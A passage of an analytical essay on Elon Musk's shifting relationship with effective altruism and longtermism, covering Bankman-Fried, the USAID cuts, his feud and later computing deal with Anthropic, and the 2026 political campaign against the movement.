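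Bankman-Fried is a far stronger example for the critics. He identified as an effective altruist, became the best-known case of someone getting rich in order to give, and funded longtermist projects with money from a company where he committed fraud. Brennan points out that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that every large movement has some members who do wrong. But critics can still ask what the movement taught him and why its leaders trusted him. Musk has no comparable history of membership for them to examine.

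Speaking to Midlane (2025), in *The curious sci-fi beliefs of the AI tech elite*, Torres also cited Musk's leadership of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, as a sign of how much power the TESCREAL bundle has. Musk did have power, but it counts as the bundle's only if he used it for the bundle's goals, and the foreign aid cuts he helped make hurt the people effective altruists first set out to help.

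### A philosophy that suits the rich

Marx's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on any claim about what caused Musk's projects. Marx writes that longtermism gives the plans of men like Musk and Bezos "a seemingly moral (and scholarly) makeover". On this account, the plans came first and longtermism made them look respectable. The date of SpaceX's founding is a problem for anyone who thinks longtermism inspired the company, but it is what we would expect if Marx is right.

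The New Republic likewise treats the endorsement as a clue to whom the philosophy serves. Its reviewer thinks Musk's praise comes closer than any other to showing longtermism's real significance, which the reviewer finds in "billionaire politics". The review cites the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more innovation. Greaves has also acknowledged that longtermist reasoning can count against transferring resources to the global poor. Both conclusions could easily appeal to a rich man.

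The philosopher Alice Crary extends the criticism to effective altruism as a whole. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she describes its growth from a modest Oxford enterprise into a network directing more than $400 million a year. She objects that longtermism and effective altruism both encourage people to look for solutions in existing economic tools, and so hinder movements for deeper change. Her argument doesn't depend on Musk's post, since it concerns what the philosophies recommend and whose position those recommendations leave undisturbed.

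The post supports part of this case. It shows that the richest person in the world was happy to associate himself with an Oxford philosopher's ideas, and MacAskill's text messages show that longtermists wanted such people on their side. Brennan replies that all social movements raise funds and approach influential people. That is true, but most movements don't claim to have worked out what matters most for the next million years, so it is fair to ask who funds that work and whether its conclusions suit them.

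But the courtship of Musk was much less successful at raising money than Torres suggests. In 2022 Torres put effective altruism's committed funding at $46.1 billion. Musk's $10 million for FLI is about 0.02% of that, and he gave it before MacAskill began texting him about Twitter.

It is also unclear how much longtermism protects Musk from criticism, since anyone who accepts the philosophy can judge his Mars plans by its own standard of how much extinction risk each dollar prevents. Marx is right that longtermism can make a billionaire's plans sound noble, but Musk gets that benefit most easily from people who hear that he cares about the future of humanity and don't ask for the calculation.

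## What has Musk said against effective altruism since?

Musk does not seem to have criticised effective altruism by name, though he posts so often that an example may exist. So far, the evidence that he has turned against the movement is indirect. He has attacked people and companies with ties to it, and attitudes that many of its members share. He usually had some other complaint against the same target, such as its politics or its competition with his own businesses.

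### Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Musk criticized Bankman-Fried rather than effective altruism, though the collapse had made the movement easy to criticize. Fortune (2023) later wrote that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had professed devotion to effective altruism and used it to justify robbing people. Musk wrote on Twitter that Bankman-Fried had set off his "bs detector", which was why he had doubted that Bankman-Fried had $3 billion to invest. In December he speculated, without offering evidence, that Bankman-Fried had spent more than $1 billion on getting Democrats elected. He did not mention the idea of getting rich in order to give in either remark, or MacAskill, who had vouched for Bankman-Fried in the March texts.

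Musk had a second occasion to criticize effective altruism a year later, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. At least two of the directors, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, had ties to effective altruism, according to Fortune. In a post quoted by the South China Morning Post, Musk wrote that the public should know why the board had taken such a drastic step, "given the risk and power of advanced AI". He was treating the danger as a reason to hear the directors out. He was replying to the investor David Sacks, who later became one of the movement's most prominent opponents in Donald Trump's circle.

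### Foreign aid and empathy

Musk's sharpest conflict with effective altruism was over his part in dismantling USAID, the main American foreign aid agency, through DOGE. While that was under way in February 2025, he posted: "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper." USAID led the President's Malaria Initiative, which supplied insecticide-treated bed nets, effective altruists' standard example of money well spent.

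Effective altruists could agree with Musk that some aid is wasted. That is a reason to rank aid programmes and protect the best ones, but the administration cancelled most of USAID's programmes within two months.

The cuts are also hard to defend on longtermist grounds. Musk told a cabinet meeting that DOGE had "accidentally canceled" Ebola prevention briefly, then restored it. MacAskill ranks preventing pandemics among the most important ways to protect the future, so a longtermist looking for savings would have checked that spending before cutting anything.

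Deccan Herald wrote that year that longtermism "aligns with" and supports Musk's vision of the future. That may be true of Mars, but neither MacAskill's arguments nor Singer's do much to support the aid cuts. MacAskill told the paper by email that longtermism does not mean ignoring people who are suffering now. Singer's drowning child argument counts more directly against the cuts, since it applies across borders and foreign aid costs the United States about one per cent of its federal budget. Musk could answer that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, as many voters believe, but he would then be rejecting the idea that effective altruism started from.

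At the end of the same month, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He also said, in a part critics often leave out, that empathy is good but people need to think it through and not respond like robots. He added that they should have empathy for "civilization as a whole". He was talking mainly about immigration, not charity.

Musk's full remark sounds closer to effective altruism than its famous half suggests. Effective altruists also distrust giving that follows a donor's feelings, since the most moving appeal is often not the one that saves the most lives. But they think empathy is too narrow, because it favours people we can see or who resemble us, and they use reasoning to extend concern to strangers, whereas Musk thinks outsiders exploit empathy too easily and uses reasoning to decide when to hold it back.

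### Anthropic, Amanda Askell and MacKenzie Scott

In early 2026 Musk attacked Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic competes with his company xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) reports that he used the same words about the company and said it hated Western civilisation.

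Musk's attack on Anthropic was not clearly an attack on effective altruism. He objected to the values he saw in the company and its model, much as he had earlier warned about programming the "woke mind virus" into AI, and someone who had never heard of effective altruism could have made the same complaint. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

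Musk's remark about Amanda Askell that February bears more directly on the book. He wrote of her, "Those without children lack a stake in the future." Askell is a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character and a long-standing member of Giving What We Can.

As Musk put it, having a stake in the future depends on having descendants, which is hard to square with MacAskill's case for longtermism. In MacAskill's example, a hiker who drops a glass bottle on the trail should pick up the pieces so that a child doesn't get cut later, whoever the child's parents are. The argument would fail if only the child's own family had a reason to care. MacAskill treats having children as one of many ways to do good. Someone without children who helps to prevent a pandemic has done more for future generations than most parents will. Musk may have meant only that parents are more likely to think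 about the future, which could be true.

Three months later Musk changed his mind about Anthropic. On 6 May SpaceX leased Colossus 1, a supercomputer built for xAI, to Anthropic. In a post reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior members of the company to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, "and was impressed". He wrote that no one had set off his "evil detector" and that Claude would "probably be good" as long as its makers kept examining themselves critically.

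Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were the same in May as in February, so they are unlikely to be why Musk called it evil. Money is a simpler explanation for his reversal. An analyst quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1. Leasing it to Anthropic brought in income from an idle machine just before SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. Roytburg puts the lease at $4 billion and reports that analysts think it had little to do with Anthropic itself. By November, company filings showed that Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

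In March 2024 Musk also condemned MacKenzie Scott, who has given away billions of dollars, much of it to groups working for social justice. He soon deleted the post, which *Elon Musk quietly takes down post calling MacKenzie Scott a threat* (Hetzner, 2024) describes as calling her a threat to civilisation. He commented on her giving again in June 2026. Scott's giving is a poor example of effective altruism, because she makes large gifts with few conditions to a great many organisations. Effective altruists would want to know how much good each organisation does per dollar, whereas Musk objected to the causes she supports.

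### The campaign of September 2026

Trump's officials began attacking effective altruism by name in the same week that Musk backed its best-known warning. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that Musk at first called this part of a "psy op", a covert effort to manipulate opinion, and said the resignation looked "like a setup".

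Musk soon changed his tone. He took credit for having warned about AI long ago, and more or less agreed that it has about a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. On a podcast on 14 September, Musk said that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point". When many people at Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own models as very dangerous, he added, "I think we should believe them". He also endorsed Amodei's proposal to pace AI development.

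On the same day, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, by now a former White House AI czar, placed groups linked to the movement in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

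Scribner doesn't list Musk among the attackers, and there is no sign that he joined them. Forlini argues that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider public anxiety about AI. If that was their aim, Musk had worked against it by telling a large audience that the anxiety was justified. He also has more credibility with Trump's supporters than any Oxford philosopher.

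Musk's motives are harder to determine. Legum notes that SpaceX sells computing to Anthropic and has its own AI models, and cites the investor Roger McNamee, who suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI are using safety as a pretext to get cheaper open models banned. A ban would help SpaceX's models too. But a real slowdown could reduce how much computing Anthropic needs, and Musk had been warning about AI for a decade before he had any such interests. His commercial position may explain why he became friendlier to Anthropic, but it is a weaker explanation for why he thinks AI is dangerous.

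He kept to this position in October. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reports that he praised Anthropic's employees on another podcast and proposed that rival laboratories check one another's models before release. In November, he mocked Anthropic because it might create the superintelligence it fears, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). Many people who worry about AI make the same criticism. It also applies to Musk, who founded xAI after years of warning about AI and whose company SpaceX, which Anthropic now pays $1.25 billion a month, supplies it with computing.

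### What Musk kept and what he rejected

Musk has kept to the longtermist themes he brought to the book in 2022. He still talks about human extinction and treats AI as a likely cause. In 2025 he was presenting Mars as a way for life to outlast the Earth, and children as a way for civilisation to continue. His one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI puts him much closer to MacAskill than to Donald Trump, whom he helped elect.

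Musk rejects the impartiality towards strangers that effective altruism and longtermism share. He cares about the future of civilisation, often meaning Western civilisation, and he spoke of Askell as if people's stake in that future came through their own children. Someone with this view can still want humanity to last for a billion years, but the view gives them little reason to pay for bed nets in another country.

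The word "rejects" may suggest that Musk once accepted more of effective altruism than he did. In 2023, The Conversation asked whether he supported the movement and contrasted him with two of its main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Musk had never described himself as a member or given in the way they do. His differences with the movement existed before the aid cuts, which made them much more visible.

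### How critics link Musk to the movement now

In 2022, Torres cited Musk's praise to show how much influence longtermists had gained. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, instead uses Musk to criticise MacAskill's judgement. Torres says MacAskill tried to persuade Musk to buy Twitter with Bankman-Fried, and complains that MacAskill has apparently never said he regrets befriending "one of the most evil people on Earth".

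MacAskill has described his part in the Twitter talks more modestly, but Torres's complaint about the friendship doesn't depend on whose account is right. Because effective altruism judges actions by their results, it's reasonable to ask about the powerful people it courted, and some effective altruists have wanted the movement's leaders to disown Musk. But the complaint also weakens Torres's older argument that Musk's conduct shows the movement's principles at work. If his conduct embarrasses effective altruism because it violates those principles, it can't easily serve as an example of them.

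Citing a whistleblower at a public relations firm, Torres also reports that MacAskill's wealthy backers gave him a $10 million budget to promote *What We Owe the Future*. Torres later describes the figure as a maximum, so MacAskill may have spent much less.

The subheading of *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, says that Silicon Valley's elite "went all in" on the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The magazine lists Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Bankman-Fried among the article's subjects. The subheading's claim is close to Marx's argument that longtermism makes the plans of the rich look respectable. But "all in" describes Moskovitz far better than Musk, whose known support amounts to some praise, a conference appearance and a gift for AI research in 2015.
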